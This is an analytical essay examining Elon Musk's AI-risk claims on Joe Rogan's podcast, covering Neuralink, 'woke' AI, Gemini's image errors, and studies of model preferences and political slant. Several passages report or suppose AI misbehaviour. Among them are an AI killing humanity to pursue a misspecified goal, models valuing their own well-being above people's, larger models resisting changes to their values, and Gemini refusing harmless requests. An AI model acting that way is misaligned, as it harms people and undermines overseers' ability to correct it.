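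An implant that sends signals into the brain raises the opposite worry, that the AI could steer the user. In 2020, Musk described the device as both "reading and writing neurons". He imagined a much later version letting people replay their memories like a film and edit them. "You could change what you think was your past," he said. He didn't discuss what would happen if somebody else edited a person's memories. When Rogan worried that something could get into a Bluetooth implant and damage it, Musk said he had been talking about bad ideas that spread between people, and didn't address the device's security.

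Chess players have already tried teaming up with stronger machines. In 2005, two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. Chess is a narrow game with a clear winner, so the comparison is limited, but it shows that a human partner can become a handicap even when the connection to the machine works well. If the same happened in business, a company competing for profit would have a reason to run its AI without a human partner.

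### The sum of human will

Musk's fourth premise assumes that billions of desires can be added up, which is often impossible. For example, three voters might rank three futures differently. Ann prefers a world with few machines, then one with many, then a settlement on Mars. Ben prefers many machines, then Mars, then few. Cara prefers Mars, then few, then many. Two of the three prefer few machines to many, two prefer many machines to Mars, and two prefer Mars to few machines, so every future loses to another and the group has no favorite. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and making each voter smarter doesn't remove it.

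Some people also want to harm others, and Musk had just told Rogan that humans would use AI as a weapon against one another. An implant that gives superhuman cognition to "anyone who wants" it would give it to those people too. Wide access does guard against a single company or government having an unbeatable AI, which is a sensible worry. In *Humans must merge with machines*, an Axios interview later in 2018, Musk said that Neuralink aimed at a "democratization of intelligence", so that no one would have a monopoly on it. But he offered the same device for both dangers, and preventing a monopoly is different from protecting people against billions of enhanced rivals.

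In 2020, Rogan raised a related problem, that the first people with implants might get so far ahead that nobody else could catch up. Musk called this "not a super huge concern". He guessed that an implant might raise a person's productivity tenfold, so a buyer could take out a loan and earn the money back quickly. He added that corporations were already far more capable than individuals, citing SpaceX, where 8,000 people could build rockets that he couldn't build alone. He worried more about AI becoming "vastly beyond us and decoupled from human will".

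A loan for the implant is a poor answer because it helps only people who buy early, while their rivals are still slow. Once everyone is ten times as productive, buyers have no advantage but still owe the money. People who refuse the operation are even worse off. Musk stressed that symbiosis was "optional", but he also said that people needed it to be "along for the ride", which leaves those who decline with little say in the outcome.

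### The 2020 and 2021 conversations

By May 2020 Neuralink had shown its technology in public, and Musk described the device on the show. A surgeon would remove a piece of skull about an inch across and put the implant in its place, with a battery and a wireless charger. A robot would insert tiny wires two or three millimeters into the brain, steering around blood vessels. The first versions would treat only injuries and illness. Musk hoped they would restore sight and movement, stop epileptic seizures and help people with Alzheimer's disease remember their children's names.

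Merging would come much later, perhaps at "version 10". Rogan feared it would mean replacing the top of the head with one full of wires. Musk agreed that full symbiosis would probably take "something like that". He said he would have an implant himself if it worked.

Musk had also changed his reason for wanting to merge with AI. In 2018 he presented merging as the best outcome once control had failed. In 2020 he asked Rogan to assume a "benign AI scenario" and argued that people would still fall behind because "we're just too dumb". Wanting to keep up with a benign AI is reasonable, but it is a matter of ambition rather than safety, and Musk did not acknowledge the change. When Rogan then asked whether people needed symbiosis to survive, Musk said it was "not a requirement".

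The excerpt of the February 2021 episode that Corporate Crime Reporter published is too short to show whether Musk discussed merging with AI. In it, he still wanted a regulator for AI, so he had not given up on outside control in favor of implants. Eight days before the episode, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Allows Monkey To Play Video Games With Its Mind* (Taub, 2021) reported the company's latest animal experiment. Musk wrote on Twitter that month that human trials might begin later in the year.

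### Predictions and results

Human trials did not begin that year. Kahn and Vanian (2022), in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup*, described "impossible deadlines" at the company and noted that many people thought Musk had exaggerated what such devices could do. The predictions he made to Rogan have mostly run late:

| Prediction | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Something interesting to announce in a few months" | September 2018 | Neuralink presented its wires and surgical robot in July 2019 |
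| An implant in a person in "less than a year" | May 2020 | First implant in January 2024, 44 months later |
| Communication without speech in five years at best, more likely ten | May 2020 | The best-case date passed in 2025; ten years would be 2030 |
| A "whole brain interface", or close to it, in about 25 years | May 2020 | Due around 2045 |

The first recipient was Noland Arbaugh, who is paralyzed below the shoulders. Musk announced in February 2024 that the patient could move a mouse pointer by thought. Meyer (2024) objected in *It’s a mistake to assume Elon Musk is lying all the time* that so large a claim needed more proof than a passing comment. Neuralink provided that proof a month later by broadcasting Arbaugh playing chess on a computer. PC Gamer quotes him as saying he was beating his friends at games in which "as a quadriplegic I should not be beating them".

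The trial also had setbacks. Some of the wires in Arbaugh's brain pulled back after the operation, and Neuralink had to change its software to make up for the lost signals. In August 2024, Musk said that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in the second patient's device were working, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. He hoped for ten recipients by the end of that year, but there were three by January 2025. Recruitment then picked up, and Neuralink counted 12 recipients that September and 21 trial participants in January 2026.

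Neuralink measures pointer control with a game in which the player clicks on squares in a grid. It reported in May 2024 that Arbaugh had reached eight bits a second, while its own engineers got about ten with an ordinary mouse. That is a remarkable result for a man who can't use his hands. It is also just under the rate that Zheng and Meister give for human behavior generally, but it doesn't prove them right, because an early device with missing signals might be slow for other reasons. An implant that went far past ten bits a second, with the user choosing every move, would be strong evidence for Musk's view, but faster reactions alone would not. According to Fortune (2024), Musk predicted that year that someone with an implant would soon outperform a professional gamer "because the reaction time would be faster". Bypassing the nerves and muscles of the arm could save a fraction of a second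 on each move without letting the player make more complex decisions.

Talking without speech has come closer in a limited sense. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech could produce 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, or about five bits a second on the measure used above. The software got about one word in four wrong when it allowed for a large vocabulary. The woman produced the words by trying to say them, whereas Musk had predicted that people would be able to communicate without words altogether.

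The whole-brain interface is much further off. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or 84 million for every electrode on Neuralink's device. Reaching nearly all of them between 2024 and 2045 would mean doubling the number of connections roughly every ten months. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Neuralink may progress much faster than that and still not reach the whole brain until decades after 2045. To protect people from superhuman AI, the interface would have to arrive first, and by 2025 Musk expected such AI well before 2045.

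### Merging after 2021

Musk still believed in merging with AI when he returned to Rogan's show as the head of xAI. In August 2024, he told Lex Fridman that Neuralink's long-term goal was to improve the symbiosis between people and AI by letting people communicate faster. He said "some sort of futuristic cyborg" was 10 to 15 years away.

It is much less clear whether Musk still presented merging to Rogan as protection against AI in later episodes. In the published accounts of the October 2023 and February 2025 episodes, he worries about what an AI's makers train it to value, and his remedy is an AI that seeks the truth. For the November 2024 episode, the reposter of a page titled *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!* advertises a discussion of how Neuralink will let humans merge with AI, but neither the title nor the description quotes Musk. He is last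 known to have made the safety argument to Rogan in May 2020, nearly four years before anyone had a Neuralink implant.

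## "Woke" AI as the danger

In 2018, Musk had expected trouble from any AI that far surpassed its makers. When he returned to Rogan's show in October 2023, he worried instead that AI might kill people because of the values its makers put into it. According to the Chinook Observer, he told Rogan that an AI programmed with "values that have led to the destruction of downtown San Francisco" could come to believe it should try to make humanity extinct.

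Musk gave the example of Les Knight, an American environmentalist who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in 1991. According to Musk, Knight "literally said" that there were eight billion people in the world and that "it would be better if there were none". Musk said an AI could conclude the same and "engineer that outcome".

The words are close to a New York Times headline about Knight from November 2022, when the world's population reached eight billion: "Earth Now Has 8 Billion Humans. This Man Wishes There Were None." Knight does want humanity to die out, but by people choosing not to have children. An AI that copied his opinions faithfully would encourage that choice. Musk added the idea of killing people, and he didn't explain why an AI that wanted humanity to die out would start killing. He also didn't name any AI that held Knight's opinions. Knight lives in Portland, Oregon,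 and his views on childbirth have no obvious connection with the troubles of downtown San Francisco.

Musk uses "woke" AI to mean AI trained to put progressive social norms above truth or human life. He called ChatGPT "pretty woke" and, as an example of political slant, cited a post by the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who had seen it write a flattering poem about Joe Biden and an unflattering one about Donald Trump. The poems might show that ChatGPT puts progressive norms above truth, but they aren't evidence that it puts them above human life.

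The Chinook Observer wrote that Musk thinks a catastrophe will happen only if an AI has caught the "woke mind virus". In the quoted remarks, Musk adds this danger to his earlier warnings without saying it is the only one. He urged care that AI not be "accidentally anti-human", and in the same conversation he still wanted regulatory oversight of a technology "maybe more dangerous than a nuclear bomb".

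### From extinction to execution

By February 2025 Musk had replaced Knight with an example of his own. He described an AI programmed to think that the worst possible thing is misgendering, or referring to someone, usually a transgender person, as the wrong gender. Musk Wiki quotes him as saying that such an AI could do something "totally crazy" and might "just annihilate all humans" to make sure that misgendering never happened again.

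In the same episode, Rogan asked whether AI could help with engineering problems such as heat shields, and Musk answered by describing an all-powerful "woke nanny AI". Sportskeeda quotes him as adding, "It just executes you if you misgender someone." Unlike the scenario in which the AI kills everybody to bring a number down to zero, this one has people surviving under a machine that punishes them for what they say.

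Musk returned to the subject in October 2025. For the first 70 minutes of that conversation, he described the "woke mind virus" mainly as something Twitter had spread before he bought it. Rogan then asked who would control superintelligence. Musk replied that nobody ultimately would, any more than chimpanzees control humans, but that the values people instill in it still matter. This answer fits his older view together with his newer one quite well, because if nobody can correct a superintelligence once it exists, its initial values matter enormously.

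He then said that people don't appreciate "the level of danger that we're in" from woke values in AI. He repeated the misgendering example and added another. He said that an AI that believes everyone must be diverse would conclude that there can be no straight white men, and so would execute him and Rogan. Speak's machine transcript garbles the key words, but SPORTbible's *Elon Musk Claims 'Straight, White Men' Could Be Executed By AI* confirms the meaning.

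This argument is much weaker than the one about misgendering. Diversity is a property of a group, and a diverse group can include straight white men. Musk was thinking of an image generator that had left white men out of historical pictures, and he remarked that he and Rogan were "not in the picture". An AI would have to treat a rule about drawing people as a rule about who may live to reach his conclusion. He may have been half joking, but he gave the example right after saying how serious the danger was.

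### Three claims that need different evidence

Musk moves quickly between three claims, and evidence for the mildest can seem to support the other two.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| **Slant:** chatbots give politically one-sided answers | Many balanced questions in several wordings, with judges from more than one party |
| **Catastrophe:** an AI with a distorted ranking of harms could pursue it until everyone is dead | A ranking that stays the same across wordings, guides what the AI does as well as what it says, and outweighs its other aims; also an AI able to carry out such a plan |
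| **Enforcement:** a powerful AI could impose an ideology on people | An AI with power over policing, money or speech, and people who cannot take that power back |

An AI could be dangerous without being politically biased. A government could use an AI with no opinions to punish dissent, and an AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of a goal unrelated to party politics. And a very slanted chatbot could have no power over anyone.

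### The misgendering example, step by step

Musk's example is short, but it contains several assumptions:

1. An AI's makers train it to treat misgendering as the worst thing that can happen.
2. The AI learns this as a fact about outcomes, so it tries to prevent misgendering by anyone, anywhere.
3. Nothing else it values, including human life, outweighs this aim.
4. It is able to kill everyone, and nobody stops it.
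5. Dead people cannot misgender anybody, so killing everyone achieves the aim.

In October 2025, Musk said that "if you eliminate all humans, then no one can get misgendered". This last step of his argument is true, but the earlier steps have problems.

The third step depends on how heavily the AI weighs each harm. Suppose it counts one death as one point of harm and one misgendering as *w* points, and expects a billion misgenderings over the next century if people survive. Killing all eight billion people adds eight billion points and avoids *w* billion, so extinction does less harm if *w* is greater than eight. If *w* were a thousandth, extinction would do 8,000 times as much harm as it prevented. In Musk's version, the AI treats misgendering as worse than anything else, including the death of everyone, so it would need to expect only one case to favor extinction.

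The second step, turning a rule into a goal, is easy to miss and probably matters most. Philosophers distinguish between a rule about one's own conduct and a goal of making something happen as rarely as possible. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong will refuse to lie, but she usually won't kill liars to reduce the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI trained never to misgender anyone can obey perfectly by controlling what it says, and killing people wouldn't help it do so. The danger arises only if training turns that rule into a goal of minimizing misgendering by anyone.

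That could happen, since engineers can't simply inspect a large model to see what it has learned. But the rule is more likely, given how Musk himself describes training. He told Rogan in October 2025 that human tutors tell the AI which answers are good or bad. Such feedback rewards the model for what it says, not directly for reducing the number of offensive remarks other people make.

An AI with this goal could pursue it without killing anyone. For example, it could persuade people to speak Finnish, which uses the same pronoun for men and women. But human extinction would be the most certain solution, and an AI that gave no weight to human life would have no reason to prefer a less harmful one.

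This is the standard worry about a misspecified objective function, as with the cleaning robot and its dust bag. Researchers have many versions, and *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) repeats an old one in which an AI told to make dinner finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. In each case, the makers leave something they care about out of the objective, and the AI sacrifices it.

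None of these examples depends on a political ideology. Musk's argument works equally well if "misgendering" is replaced with cancer, blasphemy, insults to the flag, or lying, because killing everyone would prevent those too. Musk knew this in 2017, when his example for the state governors was an AI that started a war to make money on shares. Misgendering makes the error more vivid for listeners who already dislike progressive language rules, but it may lead them to think that an AI without such rules would be safe.

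### Gemini's pictures and the nuclear question

Musk's main evidence came from Google's chatbot Gemini. In February 2024, users posted pictures it had made of Black and Native American founding fathers, a female pope, and Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice president, explained that because Google's users live all over the world, it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for a picture of football players, for example. Google had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, later blamed a lack of thorough testing.

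Musk told Rogan that Google had "programmed" the AI to lie. He said he had called Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and that Hassabis had told him another Google team changed the model after his own team built it. Only Musk has described this call to Rogan's audience, but part of it fits Raghavan's account, in which the fault lay in later tuning. Hassabis said publicly that month that Google had applied a well-intended feature too bluntly.

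Musk's and Google's accounts differ on intent. Musk described a deliberate lie, but nobody at Google wanted a picture of a Black Nazi. The company wrote a reasonable-sounding goal, applied it too widely and released the product. A rule that improves a picture of football players produces nonsense in a picture of the Constitutional Convention. This mistake is a better example of Musk's general worry than the lie he described.

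Musk also said that forcing an AI to believe a lie can drive it crazy. The pictures don't show that Gemini believed anything false about the founding fathers. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, suggested at the time that Google might be adding words about ethnic diversity to users' requests without showing them. If so, the image generator drew what the altered requests described. Musk partly accepted this when he said that the AI knows the picture is factually untrue.

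The nuclear question came up in the same weeks. Musk told Rogan that both ChatGPT and Gemini had at one point said that misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, was worse than a nuclear war in which everyone dies. In the best-known screenshot, a user asked Gemini a slightly different question, whether someone should misgender Jenner if that could stop a nuclear apocalypse, and Gemini answered no. ChatGPT had given a similar answer a year earlier, when the journalist Aaron Sibarium asked about saying a racial slur to disarm a nuclear bomb.

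These are bad answers. Almost anyone would misgender a stranger to save the world, and according to Musk even Jenner agrees. But the answers don't rank the two outcomes the way Musk said they did. Most people think a surgeon should not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, because they are applying a rule against killing, not because they believe one death is worse than five. Gemini seems to have applied a rule against misgendering with no exception for emergencies. That is foolish, but an AI that follows such a rule is the opposite of one that will do anything to reduce misgendering.

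Google's explanation dealt with the pictures, so Musk's recollection of the phone call is the only support for his claim that a team at Google trained Gemini "to prefer nuclear war". He added that such preferences are "still there" in AI models and that the models have just learned not to state them. To test that, researchers need a method that doesn't rely on asking a model directly for its opinion.

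### How models trade off lives

Mazeika and colleagues tried such a method. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 language models. A model had to choose the event it preferred by replying "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would count as having no preference.

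They then fitted a score to each event. In their statistical model, the score varies around an average μ with a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers event *x* to event *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 percent. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it is about 84 percent.

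The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. No set of scores would predict random choices well. The largest models contradicted themselves, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1 percent of the sampled triples. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, they chose their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

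The results about human lives drew the most attention. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and both above American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny such preferences if asked directly. Musk had told Rogan something similar.

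Dan Hendrycks, the last of the paper's eleven listed authors, directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI on safety since it launched in 2023. The connection is relevant because xAI gains if rival models look biased, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The team published its code for others to use.

One of those users, the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium (2025, in *AI*), reran the experiment on newer models and added race, sex and immigration status. This is almost certainly the study that Musk mentioned in October 2025, when he said that a researcher had tested how various AIs weigh people's lives, and that ChatGPT valued a white man from Germany one-twentieth as much as a Black man from Nigeria. Pirate Wires had republished the study on 24 October, a week before the episode.

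Musk got the comparison wrong. Arctotherium took the 20 to 1 figure from the original paper's results for GPT-4o, where it compares Nigerians with Americans. Germans ranked above both Britons and Americans. Nobody told GPT-4o the race of the people in that test. The rerun did find that GPT-5 valued white lives about a twentieth as much as others, so Musk may have combined a result about nationality in one model with a result about race in another. He was right that Grok was the only model the rerun found to be roughly even-handed.

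### What the exchange rates mean

A ratio of ten or twenty lives to one sounds like extreme contempt, but it depends on some arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's score for saving *N* people from a given country usually follows the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. The number *b* is the score for saving one person, and *a* measures how much the model cares about saving more. If two countries have the same *a*, then one life in the favored country equals

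N = exp(gap in b ÷ a)

lives in the other. Take a gap of 2.3. If *a* is 1, the exchange rate is about ten to one. If *a* is 2, it is about three to one, and if *a* is 0.5, it is about a hundred to one. So a model that pays little attention to numbers will produce an enormous exchange rate from a modest preference between countries. It might be bad at counting lives without despising anyone.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the preference would persist when the question changed. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favored some countries over others, as in the original paper. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in 100 percent of the comparisons.

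They also found that changing trivial details of other surveys, such as the order of the answers or whether a model replied with a number or with words, often shifted the model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries' averages. Rewording the question about terminal illness has also considerably weakened GPT-4o's national preferences, even when the model still had to choose.

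This is strong evidence against reading the exchange rates as a settled ranking. If you had to choose between saving a stranger in Lyon and a stranger in Lille, you might say Lyon every time because you once enjoyed a visit there. A researcher could use your answers to calculate an exchange rate between lives in the two cities, but you would still object to a law that treated their residents differently.

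Yet the neutral answer doesn't rule out bias in GPT-4o. Companies train chatbots to answer that all lives are equal, and a model may give that answer but still favor some lives when it has to choose, such as when a hospital has one bed and two patients. Khan and colleagues also averaged answers instead of fitting curves as the original paper did, and they warned against treating their work as proof that such tests are worthless.

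Neither experiment put a model in charge of anything. The catastrophe claim depends on an AI having a ranking that stays the same when the wording changes and that guides its actions. GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities changed with the wording. A better test would give an AI system realistic work, such as planning a relief operation, and change only the victims' nationality.

### Evidence of political slant

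The claim that AI models are politically slanted has much stronger support. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a bigger one. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted.

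The judges' ranking of companies doesn't match Musk's. He told Rogan that Google had been "marinating" in the woke mind virus so long that it was down in the marrow, but a year after the Gemini affair the judges found Google's models the least slanted overall and OpenAI's the most.

Mazeika and colleagues reached a similar general result with a different method. They had models choose between 150 American policy proposals and compared the choices with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most models clustered on the left. However, another language model simulated the politicians, so their positions in the comparison are that model's estimates.

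A fairer test than the poems Musk cited in 2023 is to give a model many paired requests from the left and the right and compare the results. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published such a test in November 2025, scoring models on whether they helped equally well with both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 got 95 and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89. There is some reason for suspicion because Anthropic was grading its own product, although it published the method and didn't rank itself first. A model can also pass this test and still lean left when a user asks for its own view.

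Pirate Wires later published two more of Arctotherium's studies. *New Data Reveals Political Bias in LLMs* (Arctotherium, 2025), published in November, reported that models also valued lives differently by political affiliation. The December study covered sexual orientation (Arctotherium, 2025), and the editors' recap of earlier findings published with it says that most models had put environmentalists and socialists above capitalists. These results come from the same forced choices that Khan and colleagues criticized, so they are better evidence of which way a model leans than of how far.

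Musk offered Rogan two explanations for the slant. Models learn from the internet, which he considers full of woke material, and human tutors then reward woke answers. There is some evidence for each. In 2024, David Rozado found that models trained on internet text but not yet tutored gave answers near the political center on average, though often incoherent ones, which suggests that the slant comes from the tutors. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of models from different companies became more similar as the models got larger, and suspected that shared training data was the cause.

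### Who would enforce an ideology

A "woke nanny AI" would need power over people, which a chatbot's opinions don't give it. Someone would have to give it that power, or it would have to take it. Mazeika and colleagues found some reassuring evidence on the second possibility. The larger a model was, the more it tended to disfavor outcomes that gave AI power through physical force, though a few capable models were exceptions. These were stated preferences, so they share the weaknesses of the other results.

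Governments are a more familiar danger. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A state that combined such a chatbot with cameras, payment records and the police would create much of what Musk fears, though with a different ideology and people still in command.

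The United States has also begun to set political terms for AI, though much milder ones. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It cited the altered popes and founding fathers and the answer about misgendering and nuclear apocalypse, and it told agencies to buy only models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Companies can still sell other models to everyone else. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology to avoid, and a later president could use the same purchasing power to demand the opposite.

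### What the framing crowds out, and what it gets right

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights, objects to all talk of extinction by AI. He told TheStreet in September 2023, before Musk's episode, that "there's no science in X risk" and that governments should deal with harms people can already see. The Chinook Observer's list of those harms includes bias and discrimination by algorithms.

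This reply to Musk is less decisive than it sounds. An AI that valued white patients one-twentieth as much as others would clearly be discriminating. Musk and Venkatasubramanian would presumably both want to know about that, and they could test for it with the same methods. Nobody can have direct evidence of an extinction before it happens, so the lack of such evidence can't settle whether to take precautions.

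An objection that is harder for Musk to answer comes from his own earlier warnings. In 2018 he feared AI as a weapon and AI that nobody could correct. In October 2025 he spent about two sentences on loss of control, then most of the next nine minutes on woke values and bias. Removing all progressive politics from a model would not stop an army from using it or make it accept correction. The "woke" label also turns a technical problem into a partisan dispute. Supporters of progressive norms can dismiss the danger as a political complaint, while opponents can stop worrying once a company promises that its AI isn't woke.

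Musk's concern is most convincing without the executions. AI companies decide what their models treat as good and bad, few outsiders see how, and the staff who decide often live in the same few places. Musk compared San Francisco's engineers to fish that don't notice the water. This is his most useful point about ideology, because a team is slow to spot a mistake that exaggerates something all its members believe. Google missed the problem with Gemini's pictures for this reason, despite its size. A company whose staff all shared Musk's politics would have the same difficulty spotting its mistakes.

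Some research makes this more worrying. If large models from rival companies come to share the same preferences, a customer can't escape a distortion by switching to another company's model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later. This is a reason to find distortions early, though it doesn't show that today's models actively resist such changes.

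As a first attempt at a remedy, the researchers retrained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. A language model played the citizens, using census profiles chosen to resemble the American population. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, and its political slant shrank. The method addresses whose values an AI should have, which Musk's talk of a virus does not, but it relies on one AI's opinions to correct another.

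## Truth-seeking AI as the remedy, and Grok as the test

Musk proposed truth-seeking AI as the remedy for AI with distorted values. According to Musk Wiki, he told Rogan in February 2025 that Grok was "at least aspirationally" maximally truth-seeking, "even if that truth is politically incorrect". In October he called truth-seeking the most important thing in AI safety and said nobody should force an AI to believe false things.

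Musk proposed a truth-seeking AI before Grok existed. In April 2023 he announced "TruthGPT", a truth-seeking rival to Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, according to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI* (2023). He explained his thinking in live audio talks on Twitter when he launched xAI that July. TechCentral reported that he preferred a "maximally curious" AI to one with morality explicitly programmed into it. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". According to CMSWire, he thought all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than people.

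xAI's summary of the discussion, reposted on a page titled *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, also gives a rough definition of truth-seeking. The AI should minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is actually true.

Musk repeated the curiosity argument to Rogan in October 2025. He said that he loves Mars but that it is "just a bunch of red rocks", and that a curious AI would want to foster humanity because people are more interesting. In the same part of the conversation, he said he wanted Grok to have "good values" and to love humanity. Those are extra requirements, and Musk didn't say how seeking the truth would produce them.

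### Accuracy, candour, neutrality and curiosity

Musk uses "truth-seeking" to mean several qualities, and an AI can have one without the others. *Accuracy* is how often its statements are true. *Candour* is whether it gives its honest assessment even when the user or the company that built it would prefer another answer. *Political neutrality* is whether it treats people and arguments from different sides by the same standard. *Curiosity* is a drive to find out what it doesn't know.

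A witness who misremembers the color of a getaway car is candid but inaccurate. A spy may know what happened and tell nobody. A newspaper that gives equal space to astronomers and believers in a flat Earth is neutral but misleading. A railway timetable can be accurate without being curious.

Musk's favorite evidence for Grok fits none of these headings except perhaps neutrality. He told Rogan twice in October 2025 that Grok was the only AI that weighed human lives equally. If so, xAI deserves credit. But the equal worth of human lives is a moral principle, and research into the universe can't establish it as a fact. A company that trains its model to follow that principle is programming morality into it, which Musk had hoped in 2023 to avoid.

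### Why knowing the truth doesn't make an AI safe

In the textbook account of rational choice, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *o* stands for each possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent does *a*, and U(o) is how much the agent values it. Seeking the truth makes the agent's probabilities more accurate but doesn't change its values, so the agent gets better at achieving what it already wants. For example, the same pharmacology textbook can help a doctor treat patients and a poisoner kill people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis.

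Musk's examples fit Bostrom's view better than his own remedy of truth-seeking AI. The AI he described to the governors in 2017, which started a war to make money on shares, would have needed accurate beliefs about airlines and armies. The AI that kills everyone to prevent misgendering makes no factual mistake. The problem in both cases is what the AI values, so more facts wouldn't help.

Musk could reply that he wants truth to be the goal itself, but then it matters how xAI defines that goal. An AI told only to minimise its errors could succeed by making the world easier to predict. For example, it would make fewer errors forecasting Houston's traffic if the city were empty.

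In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained AI agents to be curious by rewarding them only for reaching situations they had failed to predict, and not for their scores in games. The agents did surprisingly well, getting through many levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The researchers then put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel at random. The agent could now earn rewards without exploring, and it took much longer to learn the way to the goal. By that measure of curiosity, the random screen was more interesting than the maze, and what a more advanced AI finds interesting might be just as far from what Musk has in mind.

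Even an AI that found people fascinating might not need many of them. If it wanted to know what share of humanity held some opinion, it could find out to within about a tenth of a percentage point by questioning a random sample of one million of the world's 8 billion people. Other kinds of curiosity might justify sparing more people, but the argument gives no reason for the AI to keep everyone alive or let them live as they please.

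A curious AI might also experiment on people. Between 1932 and 1972, the United States Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to learn how the disease progressed without treatment. It didn't tell them what the study was for. After penicillin became the standard cure, it withheld the drug because the researchers needed the men to stay ill to find the truth they were seeking.

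Musk compared how AI might treat people to how people treat chimpanzees. People could wipe out every chimp and gorilla, he told Rogan in October 2025, but they try to preserve the animals' habitats, and "in a good scenario" AI would do the same for humans. In 2018 he had used chimps to make the opposite point, that people hardly think about them. The record supports his 2018 point. Africa may have had a million or more wild chimps in 1900 and has fewer than 300,000 today. American laboratories experimented on captive chimps for decades, until the National Institutes of Health ended its support in 2015. Dazed (2023) raised the same objection when Musk launched xAI, noting that people are very curious about nature but have still destroyed rainforests and whole species.

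A better case for truth-seeking than the one Musk made is based on candour. If an AI reliably tells its makers what it is planning and why, they can notice a bad goal and correct it before the AI becomes too powerful to stop. They lose that chance if the AI hides its reasons or tells people what they want to hear. This argument would work just as well for an AI with no curiosity. It also fits Musk's view that nobody will control a superintelligence once it exists, since candour would be most useful before then.

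Curiosity does offer some protection against extinction. An AI that doesn't know what it will want to study in a thousand years has a reason not to destroy the only civilization it has found. But it could preserve humanity for study and still keep people captive.

Some philosophers would go further and say that morality consists of facts, so a truth-seeking AI would eventually discover that cruelty is wrong. They may be right about morality, but an AI could know that something is wrong and do it anyway, as people often do, unless its makers had also given it a reason to care.

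Finally, Musk told Rogan that as long as one AI is truth-seeking and fair, people will compare the others with it, and embarrassment will force rival companies to improve. That could work for faults that customers can see. Google, for example, stopped Gemini from making pictures of people within weeks of public ridicule. But embarrassment would do little about a hidden goal, and Musk's argument assumes that Grok is the honest AI.

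### Who decides what is true

Some questions can be settled by a test, such as whether a computer program runs or a heat shield survives re-entry, and xAI can train a model on them without asking anyone's opinion. On political questions, somebody has to choose the sources and grade the answers, and in 2025 Musk repeatedly did so in public.

In June of that year Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false", blamed "legacy media" and said xAI was working on it. Grok's answer had decent evidence behind it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, later counted more deaths from right-wing than from left-wing attacks since 2020.

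In July a user objected when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk apologized for an "idiotic" response and promised a fix by morning. The next version named low birth rates, which Musk has warned about for years. Both answers are value judgments, because people who agree on all the evidence may still fear different things most.

Four days before the October 2025 episode, xAI also launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. Fortune (2025) quotes Musk as saying Grok looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page and determines "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) criticizes Grokipedia for blurring established knowledge into "one opaque voice". On Wikipedia, by contrast, readers can see who changed a sentence and argue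 with them.

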